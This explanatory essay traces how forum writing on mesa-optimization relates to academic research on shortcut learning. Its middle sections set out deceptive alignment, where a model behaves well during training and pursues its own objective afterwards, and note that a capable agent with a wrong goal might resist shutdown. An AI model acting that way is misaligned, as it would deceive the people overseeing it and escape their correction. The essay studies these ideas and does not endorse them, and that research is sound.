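# Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning: parallel discovery or translation?

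## What are the two ideas, and what is a parallel discovery?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine learning models to solve a task with a rule that works on the data at hand but fails elsewhere. The terms come from two research communities that seldom published in the same places. In 2019, writers on the Alignment Forum, a website about the risks of advanced AI, described the problem as one of learned goals and called it mesa-optimization. Academic researchers had long studied related failures as problems of data. In 2022, two papers, one from David Krueger's group at the University of Cambridge and one from the AI laboratory DeepMind, brought goal misgeneralization into the academic literature. These papers may present an independent discovery,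 or they may restate forum ideas for machine learning researchers.

Two examples show how similar the ideas are. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail on a cow at the beach.

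Two descriptions fit the same run of the game-playing agent. A forum writer would say that the agent learned the wrong goal. It still dodges enemies and clears obstacles, but its behaviour fits the aim of reaching the right-hand end rather than getting the coin. An academic researcher would say that position and reward were correlated in training, that the agent came to rely on position, and that the correlation then no longer held.

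The cow example is easy to describe in academic language, with grass as the shortcut. Forum language fits it less well. We could say the classifier's "goal" was to detect grass, but a classifier only outputs labels, and it is hard to identify a skill that it kept while pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues grant that failures of capability and failures of goal are difficult to tell apart in such systems. They argue that the two are easier to distinguish in a game, where capability corresponds roughly to understanding how the environment works and the goal to the reward.

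### Training, testing and what changes in between

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them until the function does well on a set of examples. In supervised learning each example pairs an input x, such as a photograph, with a right answer y, such as the label "cow". A loss function ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(x) lies from y, and a procedure called the optimizer looks for parameters that bring down the average loss over the n training examples:

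(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This sum does not depend on why an answer is right. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and nothing else does, a function that responds to grass will get the same score as one that responds to cows.

Researchers check the trained model on test data, which are examples held back from training. They usually split one collection at random, so both parts come from the same probability distribution. This test can reveal that a model has only memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on grass, because the cows in the test data stand on grass too. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on later. Researchers call the later data out-of-distribution (OOD), and the beach photograph is an example.

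Reinforcement learning, the method used to train the game-playing agent, doesn't give the agent right answers to learn from. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, which depends on the state, the action and the next state. Training changes the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so that the agent collects more reward over time. The policy typically stays fixed after training, so an agent that then runs past the coin gets no correction. Distribution shift here can be a change in what the agent observes or in how the environment responds to its actions.

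Many different rules may fit the training data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. The rule a model learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, data, loss function and optimizer makes some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could classify these pictures by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. People use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured it over the other two. The network was fully connected, meaning that each pixel had its own separate weights, and it learned position. Its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when position no longer indicated the answer. A convolutional network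 applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, and this design would have prevented it from taking the shortcut.

### The forum and the conferences

LessWrong is a public discussion site about reasoning, science and AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site, built by the same team, for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. It replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from about 2015, according to the wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*. LessWrong's lead developer announced the launch on 29 October 2018, after two months of open testing (Habryka (2018), in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The two sites share a database, and Forum posts also appear on LessWrong. Anyone can join LessWrong, but the Forum has only about 50 to 100 members, according to its guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Members can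 post without review and can promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum. The founders preferred this arrangement to a journal or a conference because they thought immediate publication and ratings by many readers would serve a young field better. By the Forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts.

Both sites overlap with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank the risks of advanced AI near the top of their priorities. Effective altruist grants helped pay to build the Forum. The Forum's guide lists Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the movement, among the institutions that support the field, alongside DeepMind and OpenAI. The memberships still differ, since effective altruists also work on global poverty and animal welfare, and many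 LessWrong users do not consider themselves effective altruists. The *EA Survey 2022* also found that LessWrong seems to have become less important over the years as a way into the movement.

Machine learning researchers publish at conferences more than in journals. They submit papers to yearly meetings such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, anonymous reviewers score them, and the organisers publish the accepted ones. Many authors also post a preprint, a public draft, before the reviewers decide. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted 489 submissions to ICLR in 2017 and 11,663 in 2025, with about 31% accepted over the whole period. Selection is noisy, and in a NeurIPS experiment that Huang cites, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 25.9% of them. Reviewers look for exact definitions, experiments and comparison with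 earlier published work, so an idea that begins as a forum essay needs substantial reworking to be accepted.

The separation was never complete. Some of the Forum's members work at industrial laboratories and publish at the same conferences as non-members. More recently, a group of alignment researchers has begun setting up a philanthropically funded journal, which they describe in *An Alignment Journal*.

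### Merton on multiple discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out calculus, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele and Joseph Priestley each found oxygen. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, in which two or more parties make the same finding without learning it from each other. In the best-known treatment of the subject, *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the American sociologist Robert Merton argued that "singletons", discoveries that only one person ever made, are the odd cases that need explaining. He held that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", a phrase quoted in the essay *Classics in Historiography of Science*. One of his examples is Henry Cavendish, many of whose findings remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again.

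A follow-up paper, Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), explains that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to a problem, whether because society needs an answer or because the science itself has led them there. Merton's definition of a multiple discovery covers people who reach a result at about the same time, as well as someone who reaches it years later without knowing of the earlier work. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had published a list of some 150 cases in 1922, and Merton found that many kinds of writers had been independently rediscovering the pattern for centuries.

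Merton also distinguished making a discovery from getting it heard. Other scientists can overlook a published finding until someone rediscovers it, and each rediscovery makes the field more likely to absorb it. By the same logic, a result well known to forum readers could be new to a conference audience. Merton was more careful about inevitability than the slogan suggests, because historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed.

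In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) tested the thesis on a larger collection than Merton's 264 cases. They took 12,564 influential papers and grouped those that had displaced the same earlier work in later citations, treating the papers in each group as functionally equivalent. Under Merton's model, discoverers arrive independently and at random, so the number per discovery should follow a Poisson distribution. Li and colleagues instead found a long tail, both in their data and in Merton's own cases, with a few problems drawing far more discoverers than the model predicts. They conclude that Merton's central claim, that discoveries grow out of their historical setting, is right even though his mathematics was wrong.

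Their method finds papers that do the same job, but it doesn't show that the authors were unaware of each other's work. For example, they say Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double helix of DNA in 1953, but James Watson and Francis Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's work before they finished their model. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, found a related problem when they checked by hand 80 highly cited papers that their citation measure had matched. They counted 64 as simultaneous discoveries. In 34 of these, the authors openly referred to the rival paper. The other 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several of their own publications.

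Huang found simultaneous discovery to be much rarer in machine learning than in physics. Huang started with 483,809 pairs of ICLR papers that appeared in the same year, shared no authors and influenced later work in similar ways. Filtering left 162 pairs, of which only four were on the same topic. Huang suggests this is because preprints let researchers see and cite a rival's draft early, so what might have been two separate discoveries becomes one paper building on another. This is some reason to doubt claims that two machine learning papers made a discovery independently. It is less relevant when one idea appeared on a forum and the other at a conference, because Huang's data contain no forum posts and the comparison leaves out papers from different years.

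### The possible verdicts and the evidence

Independent discovery would mean that academic researchers reached the idea without learning it from the Alignment Forum. A common source would mean that both communities drew on something older. One candidate is the comparison with evolution, since natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who care about food and love. Langosco and colleagues credit this analogy to a 2010 paper, which appeared years before the forum existed. Translation would mean that someone took the idea from the forum and restated it in definitions and experiments that conference reviewers accept. A translator can still contribute a great deal, since the hardest part may be writing a definition exact enough to test or building the first working demonstration.

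The history could mix parallel discovery and translation. Research on shortcuts could be wholly independent of the forum even if the 2022 papers were not. A single paper could also combine a concept from a forum post, a test environment from an academic benchmark and an explanation from the literature on inductive bias.

| Evidence | Points to independent discovery | Points to a common source | Points to translation |
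|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | The versions appear close together, or far apart with no sign of contact | Both versions follow an older work | The forum version comes clearly first |
| Citations | Neither side cites the other for the main idea | Both sides cite the same older work | The paper cites forum posts for the main idea |
| People | The authors have no ties to the forum | The authors share teachers or training | The authors write on the forum or work with people who do |
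| Experiments | The authors designed their own | Both sides adapt an older design | The authors credit forum posts for the design |
| Funding | The money comes from unconnected sources | One funder supported both lines of work | Funders of alignment research paid for the paper |
| Content | The core claim matches but the framing differs | Both versions keep features of the older work | The paper keeps distinctions peculiar to the forum |

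These kinds of evidence differ in strength. An acknowledged source for a particular experiment is strong evidence. A missing citation proves little, because scientists stop citing the origin of an idea once their peers take it for granted, a process Merton called obliteration by incorporation. Authors' own accounts can also mislead. Merton noted that when a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, the biography tends to describe a priority dispute soon afterwards. Authors' accounts are therefore most reliable when they credit someone else. Funding is the weakest evidence, because a grant can draw researchers to a problem without giving them the answer, and concentrated attention is one of the conditions under which Merton expected people to make the same discovery separately.

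Two communities have made a parallel discovery only if they discovered the same idea, so we should first compare the content of the two ideas. This comparison is easy to get wrong in hindsight, because a reader who knows the 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization can find hints of it in almost any older remark about spurious correlations. These are links between a feature and the right answer that hold in the training data but not in general. Such a remark expresses the same idea only if its writer also distinguished losing a skill from keeping the skill but using it for the wrong goal.

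## What did the 2019 mesa-optimization paper argue?

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the forum's account of learned goals its full form in June 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They defined a set of terms and used them to argue that training can produce a system with its own objective, which may differ from the one its programmers specified. They ran no experiments. Most parts of the argument were older, and one dates from before LessWrong existed.

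### The forerunners

On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and other speculative technology, why people are not "faithful servants" of their genes. Natural selection had given people desires that usually led to children, and they grew up with beliefs, often religious, that favoured large families. But birth control let people satisfy the desires without having children, and new ideas spread too quickly for the old beliefs to resist them. Dai expected a superintelligence to get around built-in desires and constraints just as easily.

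Few people noticed this message, although it came seven years before the paper that Langosco and colleagues credit for the evolution analogy. Dai reposted it much later, in *My 2003 post on the evolutionary argument for AI*, and admitted having largely forgotten it. Dai thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, "probably reinvented" the idea around 2016. That would make it a multiple discovery within one small community, but the reinvention may not have been fully independent, since MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had started the mailing list.

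In *Magical Categories* (August 2008), Yudkowsky approached the problem through data. He criticised the computer scientist Bill Hibbard's proposal to train simple machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. To explain why, he told a story about army researchers who trained a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. The network sorted another 100 photographs perfectly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true, and the essayist Gwern Branwen concluded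 in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* that it probably never happened.

The argument doesn't depend on the story. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into "yes" and "no". Any realistic training set is consistent with a vast number of these sortings. Yudkowsky concluded that the learner's inductive bias determines which one it picks, and that this bias may not match what the user has in mind. This is essentially the academic account of underspecification and distribution shift, without those terms. He added the case of a highly capable machine acting on the wrong category. In Hibbard's scheme, however, the programmers deliberately install the learned category as the machine's goal, whereas later forum writers worried about goals that nobody had installed.

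That worry appears in *Optimization daemons*, an article Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website of explanatory pages. The LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name dates the article to "probably" 2016. Yudkowsky argued that strong optimization of a system can turn it into an optimizer in its own right, a "daemon" of the process that made it. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection. Their goals at first fit well with reproduction, but diverged from it after people began to share ideas and their abilities grew quickly. Yudkowsky listed four ways for an AI developer to stay safe. The optimization could be too weak to create a daemon, or it could search only systems too simple to contain one. Failing that, the AI doing the optimizing would have to understand the problem well enough to avoid making daemons, or make only subsystems that share its goals and safety properties.

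The alignment researcher Paul Christiano arrived at a related worry in 2016 through the theory of prediction. The universal prior, or Solomonoff prior, is an idealised method of prediction that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* restates Christiano's argument that some short programs would simulate whole universes in which intelligent life evolves. The inhabitants might work out that someone was using their world's output as a prediction. They could then keep that output accurate for a long time, so that their program gained weight, and falsify it when an important decision depended on it.

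Critics replied that the inhabitants could not know which part of their world counted as output. Another doubter had thought that a predictor that allows for such interference is simply reasoning well, but later came to agree partly with Christiano, as *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* explains. Whether or not the argument is right about the universal prior, it introduced the idea of a predictor that does well in the past for reasons that give no assurance it will do well in the future.

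In two posts from February 2017, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, asked whether a better-designed agent would escape the problem. *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (Taylor, 2017) imagines an agent that wants a rocket to Neptune and can either design one or simulate an alien civilization and ask for its design. The aliens' rocket might work but also carry robots that serve the aliens. In Taylor's toy model, the agent can check that a design works but lacks a fact needed to find one. The simulated designer knows that fact, so the agent accepts a design that works but is treacherous. Taylor thought this a strange position for an ideal agent, which should be able to learn whatever its own simulation had worked out. Twelve days later, *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* argued that real agents probably could not always do this efficiently and would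 have to use some of their resources for defence, much as whales need defences against cancer.

Christiano's *Open question* (2018) brought the discussion closer to ordinary machine learning. If someone searches for an algorithm that has predicted well so far and uses it to predict the future, the search might find a daemon that predicts well only because good predictors survive. Christiano asked whether this could happen if the search always picked the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves the problem. Intuitively it could not, because a smaller circuit could leave out the reasoning about whether to predict well and simply predict. Christiano had no proof, and named "understanding what we are talking about" as the most serious difficulty.

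### An optimizer inside a model

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to supply the missing definitions and to replace the word "daemon", which they thought made the problem sound too human. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of options, such as outputs, plans or policies, for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, rather than on how it behaves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap does none. An image classifier usually isn't one either, since training optimizes it to make few errors but the finished network does not itself optimize anything. A chess program that compares possible lines of play and picks the best is an optimizer.

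Training is a search through possible settings of a model's parameters. The paper calls the training procedure the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the search settles on a model that is itself an optimizer, that model is a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to choose between options is its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the model is an optimizer one level below the training procedure. "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a small agent hidden inside it.

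The authors write the relation between the two objectives as a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)]

π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, π for a policy and E for an average over situations. The first equation describes training, which chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The second describes a model with parameters θ that chooses the policy scoring best on its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first equation. Training scores only behaviour, so any mesa-objective that produces high-scoring behaviour on the training data can persist through training.

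The 2019 paper also defines a behavioral objective, the objective that a system appears to pursue. Formally, this is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, though only the trivial one of behaving like a bottle cap. The idea comes from a 2018 paper by Jan Leike, David Krueger and colleagues, which described a "reward-result gap" between the reward used in training and the reward that the trained system's behaviour implies. Krueger's group later published one of the 2022 papers.

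"Risks from Learned Optimization" splits alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what the programmers want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. A developer could solve the outer problem by writing a perfect reward function and still get a system that pursues something else.

Why would training produce a search process at all? The authors answer with a toy model that measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the number of remaining candidates. Suppose that an environment has N different versions, each needing its own policy, and that the base optimizer has P bits to spend. It can tune the model for each version directly, or spend f(x) bits on building a model that can do x bits of searching for itself. The total optimization applied to each version is then

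(P − f(x))/N + x

Direct tuning has to be shared among all N versions, but the model can apply its whole search to whichever version it encounters. Suppose that one more bit of search ability takes 50 bits of training effort. With ten versions, each loses 5 bits of tuning and gains 1 bit of search, which is a net loss. With a thousand versions, each loses only 0.05 bits of tuning for the same gain, so the search is worthwhile. Varied environments should therefore favour mesa-optimizers.

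A preference for compact models also favours mesa-optimizers. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for finding paths, so a training process that favours short programs might produce a solver for all mazes after seeing only one. A limit on running time has the opposite effect, because searching takes time. The authors called their toy model's assumptions questionable and their work as a whole "still only speculative". They thought that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. They also thought that researchers would struggle to recognise one, because there was no general and precise definition of an optimizer and neural networks were hard to interpret.

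### The red doors

In the paper's simplest example, developers train an agent to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. The base objective, O_base, gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. An alternative objective, O_alt, does the same for reaching something red. Both objectives give the same rewards throughout training. The developers then put the agent in mazes with blue doors, and with red objects that are not doors.

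| Situation | O_base ("reach a door") | O_alt ("reach something red") |
|---|---|---|
| Training: the agent reaches a red door | 1 | 1 |
| Later: the agent reaches a blue door | 1 | 0 |
| Later: the agent reaches a red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 |

An agent that learned O_base will go to the blue doors, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" would call it robustly aligned. An agent that learned O_alt will navigate each maze just as skilfully but end up at the red objects. It is pseudo-aligned, meaning its objective agreed with the base objective on the training data but not beyond it. The paper adds in a footnote that the agent might also fail to generalize at all, for instance by getting lost.

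The reward was correct throughout, since the programmers wanted an agent that reaches doors and rewarded it for reaching them. "Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that in such cases the system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". Yudkowsky's account of the tank network did not distinguish losing a skill from keeping the skill but using it to pursue the wrong goal. That distinction is the core of the later definition of goal misgeneralization.

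A developer who anticipated the problem could add some blue doors to the training mazes. This would rule out "reach something red" but not other wrong objectives, such as "reach something rectangular". "Risks from Learned Optimization" considers a general version of this remedy, in which developers search for training situations that expose every wrong objective that is easier to find than the right one. If shorter objectives are easier to find, and the right objective takes n bits to write down, almost 2^n shorter bit strings could encode a rival. The authors therefore expect the remedy to become exponentially harder as the intended objective grows more complex.

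### How a wrong objective survives training

The authors describe several ways for a mesa-optimizer to be pseudo-aligned, mostly using imaginary cleaning robots as examples. In proxy alignment, the model pursues something that was correlated with the base objective in training. One robot maximizes the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor. Sweeping causes the floor to be clean, so the robot cleans well until it gets the chance to scatter the dust back and sweep again. Another robot maximizes the dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans floors only as a means of collecting dust, so when it comes across a potted plant, it vacuums up the soil. More generally, a proxy can survive whenever some third quantity raises both the proxy and the base objective in the training environment.

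Approximate alignment occurs when the model's internal objective differs slightly from the base objective, perhaps because the network cannot represent the base objective exactly. In suboptimality alignment, the model does what the programmers want only because of a mistake. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence, and whose model of the world wrongly includes the rule that vacuuming destroys dirt. The robot cleans well until it corrects the mistake. People usually hope that a more capable system will behave better, but in this case it would behave worse.

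"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives three main reasons to expect proxy objectives. One is unidentifiability, the paper's term for underspecification where the competing rules are objectives. Many wrong objectives fit the data but only a few right ones do, so the paper argues that most mesa-optimizers that score well will be pseudo-aligned. Sometimes training can't select the right objective even when the data show which one it is. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes lamplight, so training, which selects on behaviour, can't distinguish them.

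The argument from numbers is limited because training doesn't choose at random among the objectives that fit the data, so their number is weak evidence of which one it will find. Yudkowsky had made the same point about categories in 2008, when he attributed the outcome to how the learner performs induction. The other two reasons are attempts to identify which objectives training favors.

The second reason is pre-computation. A model that pursued the base objective itself would have to work out which actions serve it in each new situation. A model that already values good proxies can skip that step and use its computation for planning. The paper's example is a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To learn not to stub its toe, this child would have to realise that doing so slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child that dislikes pain needs no such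 reasoning. Yudkowsky had raised the same puzzle in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, which asks why natural selection gave people any motive except genetic fitness. Because proxies save computation, developers who penalise running time make a mesa-optimizer less likely to arise, but make any that does arise more likely to pursue a proxy.

The third reason is compression. Because there are so many wrong objectives, the authors expected that some would usually be simpler than any right one, and that a training process biased towards simplicity would favour them. For example, "something red" is easier to detect in an image than "a door". This argument and the one from pre-computation are hypotheses about inductive bias, and the authors offered no measurements for either.

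Deceptive alignment is the paper's most worrying case. It requires a mesa-optimizer whose objective extends beyond the next change to its parameters. The mesa-optimizer must also model the fact that training selects it for some base objective, and must expect the threat of modification to end. Such a system would serve its own objective best by scoring well in training and pursuing that objective afterwards. In the paper's example, the base objective is to reach corner A of a small grid, but the agent's objective is to reach corner B as many times as possible over five runs. Training corrects the agent if it makes a wrong move in either of the first two runs, and then stops. An agent that goes straight to B gets there once before training corrects it, while an agent that goes to A twice and then to B gets there three times. Further training on the same kind of data would not correct the second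 agent, because it makes no errors in training.

### Evolution as an example, and its limits

Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as a base optimizer that selects for genetic fitness, and the human brain as a mesa-optimizer that it produced. People who choose not to have children competently pursue their own objectives while scoring badly on evolution's. Plants do not fit the pattern, they say, because they respond to their surroundings with rules that natural selection fixed in advance, without doing any search.

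"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents the evolution analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen, with the caveat that the analogy is not expected "to live up to intense scrutiny". The paper also describes two differences from machine learning. First, evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this bottleneck favours compact brain designs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network's parameters directly. Second, early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected their genetic fitness, so evolution could have made them care about their genes only by building in that knowledge from birth. A machine learning system may encounter plenty of information about its base objective, which makes the objective easier to represent. Both differences suggest that evolution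 may have been more prone to produce proxies than today's training methods are. However, information about the base objective can also help a system to be deceptively aligned.

### What depends on internal search

Much of the argument would also apply to a system that does no search. A maze agent made only of learned reflexes, such as turning towards red patches and away from walls, would earn full reward in training and go to red objects afterwards. An observer could not tell it apart from a mesa-optimizer that pursues O_alt. The two agents have the same behavioral objective in these mazes, although only the mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective. Unidentifiability and a bias towards simple rules affect both agents.

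Two claims in *Risks from Learned Optimization* depend on the trained system planning or searching. Deceptive alignment requires a system that models its own training and plans around it. The authors also expected a mesa-optimizer to behave competently in unfamiliar situations because it searches for the best action each time. It can therefore keep pursuing its objective where no training example gives guidance, while a set of reflexes is more likely to fail. The authors treated this as an assumption and wrote that it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent goals. An experiment in which an agent skilfully pursues the wrong goal therefore does not demonstrate mesa-optimization unless the experimenters also find a search process inside the agent.

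*Risks from Learned Optimization* also linked part of its subject to problems that machine learning researchers already knew. It called pseudo-alignment "a particular way in which a learned system can fail to be robust", and it took its definition of robustness to distribution shift from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It described unidentifiability, where many rules besides the intended one fit the training data, as a common problem in machine learning. The same problem, it said, is why classifiers misclassify adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error. It also compared unidentifiability to a known problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where the same behaviour can fit many reward functions, and said that a solution there should help with mesa-optimizers too.

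The one exception is the appearance of an unwanted optimizer, which "Risks from Learned Optimization" does not treat as a robustness problem. Its reason is that a system that robustly pursues a flawed base objective may do more harm than one that stops working outside its training environment.

Hubinger and colleagues cite 35 works. About 20 are machine learning papers, on subjects such as planning networks, adversarial attacks and formal verification. Another eight or so are posts and essays by forum writers, including the Arbital article and Christiano's posts on the universal prior and minimal circuits. None of the titles mentions spurious correlations, dataset bias or shortcuts. Hubinger and colleagues connected their idea to robustness from the start, but without drawing on the academic literature closest to the red-door example. Their vocabulary soon replaced the older one on the forum,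 and LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* entry now lists their paper as the main reference for the concept.

### Robustness with two axes

In August 2019, Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, published *2-D Robustness*, a short post on an idea that the team had found useful but left out of the paper. Researchers usually measure robustness as a single quantity, the amount of performance a system loses when the data change. Mikulik (2019) proposed two quantities, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the base objective. For example, a maze agent that bumps into walls when the doors turn blue has lost its capabilities, while one that walks efficiently to a red vase has kept them but is pursuing the wrong objective. Both score zero on the base objective, so a single measure of robustness can't distinguish them.

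Mikulik thought that competent pursuit of the wrong objective was generally the more dangerous failure, because a sufficiently capable agent might resist human attempts to shut it down. On this view, making a system's capabilities more robust is an improvement only if its objective is equally robust. People might prefer some systems to be completely confused in new situations. The single measure does not naturally lead to this conclusion, because on that measure more robustness is always better. The conclusion also applies to systems that do no internal search, which separates the red-door problem from most of the theory of mesa-optimizers.

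Mikulik admitted that the two axes had no obvious measure. In the comments on *2-D Robustness*, one reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Another offered a classifier that mislabels a doctored picture of a panda, but the first reader asked why this was not a failure to keep the objective "classify pandas accurately". A better example, from robotics, is a robot that plans by searching for actions that score well on a reward function its programmers wrote by hand. In an unfamiliar setting, the search may be too hard and the robot may perform badly, even though its objective has not changed.

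More fundamentally, behaviour alone cannot show whether a system is incompetent or pursuing the wrong goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann had proved that an observer cannot uniquely split a policy into a goal and a method of pursuing it, even with a preference for simple explanations. For example, an agent that maximizes a reward perfectly behaves just like one that is perfectly bad at maximizing the opposite reward. The commenter who gave the robotics example replied that other evidence is available, since people can often tell incompetence from bad intent in one another, and researchers can retrain a model slightly to see whether a missing skill returns. Another reader suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behaviour in the new setting, training a fresh system on that reward, and counting the training steps it needs to catch up. A large number would mean that the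 original system was still highly capable, whatever it was pursuing. Within a month of Mikulik's post, other forum writers were proposing simple environments to test for wrong objectives directly.

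## What did academic machine learning know about shortcuts?

Academic researchers had watched trained systems succeed for the wrong reasons long before 2019. They mostly studied systems that label data, such as image classifiers, and looked for the cause in the data and the training method rather than in a learned goal. By the end of 2020 they had a general account of shortcuts, several training methods intended to prevent them, and a few experiments on agents. The models in this work are small and old by 2026 standards, and current systems may make the same mistakes more or less often.

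### From Clever Hans to hospital scans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to small movements its questioners made without noticing. When the questioner didn't know the answer, the horse got it wrong. Geirhos and colleagues tell a similar story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have crude colour vision at best. The rats were smelling the paint on the walls, and they could no longer find their way once the experimenters controlled for smell.

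Computer scientists knew the legend of the tank detector, which Yudkowsky retold in 2008. Geirhos and colleagues, citing Gwern Branwen's essay, list it among the older names for shortcut learning. They also list covariate shift and dataset bias, which researchers had studied more precisely.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y|X), the same. A cow on a beach is still a cow, so beach photographs differ from farm photographs only in P(X). The change would not affect a perfect classifier, but an imperfect one may do badly on inputs that were rare in training.

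In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to guess which standard image collection a photograph came from, and it did much better than chance. Each collection therefore had its own recognisable style, and a model trained on one could come to depend on that style.

Between 2016 and 2019, researchers reported several specific cases of shortcut learning. Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow. In 2018, researchers reported that classifiers missed cows on beaches, and that another network described a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

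John Zech and colleagues studied a more serious case, a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on its scans. Some hospitals have many more pneumonia patients than others, so the network could make reasonably good predictions from the hospital alone.

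Language tests had similar weaknesses. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did well on a test of picking the correct line of argument. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that looking for the word "not" was enough to beat chance. When they removed such cues, BERT did no better than guessing.

### Shortcuts as decision rules

In April 2020, Geirhos and colleagues brought these cases together under one name. Their definition of a shortcut depends on which tests a decision rule passes. The stars and moons from the introduction illustrate all four possibilities:

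| Type of rule | Training pictures | New pictures of the same kind | Pictures of a different kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | Fails | Fails | Fails | Answer "star" whenever a white pixel appears |
| Overfitting solution | Works | Fails | Fails | Memorise each training picture |
| Shortcut | Works | Works | Fails | Go by position |
| Intended solution | Works | Works | Works | Go by shape |

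The taxonomy depends on human purposes as well as on test results. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", and that people usually can't write down the intended rule for complex problems. A mathematical description of the data is therefore not enough to identify a shortcut, because someone also has to specify what the system was for. The forum's account likewise requires someone to specify what the designers wanted.

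Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources. The first is the data, which may contain what they call shortcut opportunities. Cows spend most of their time on grass, so a representative sample of cow photographs will contain a correlation between cows and grass. A larger sample will usually contain it too, which is why Geirhos and colleagues doubted that more data would solve the problem.

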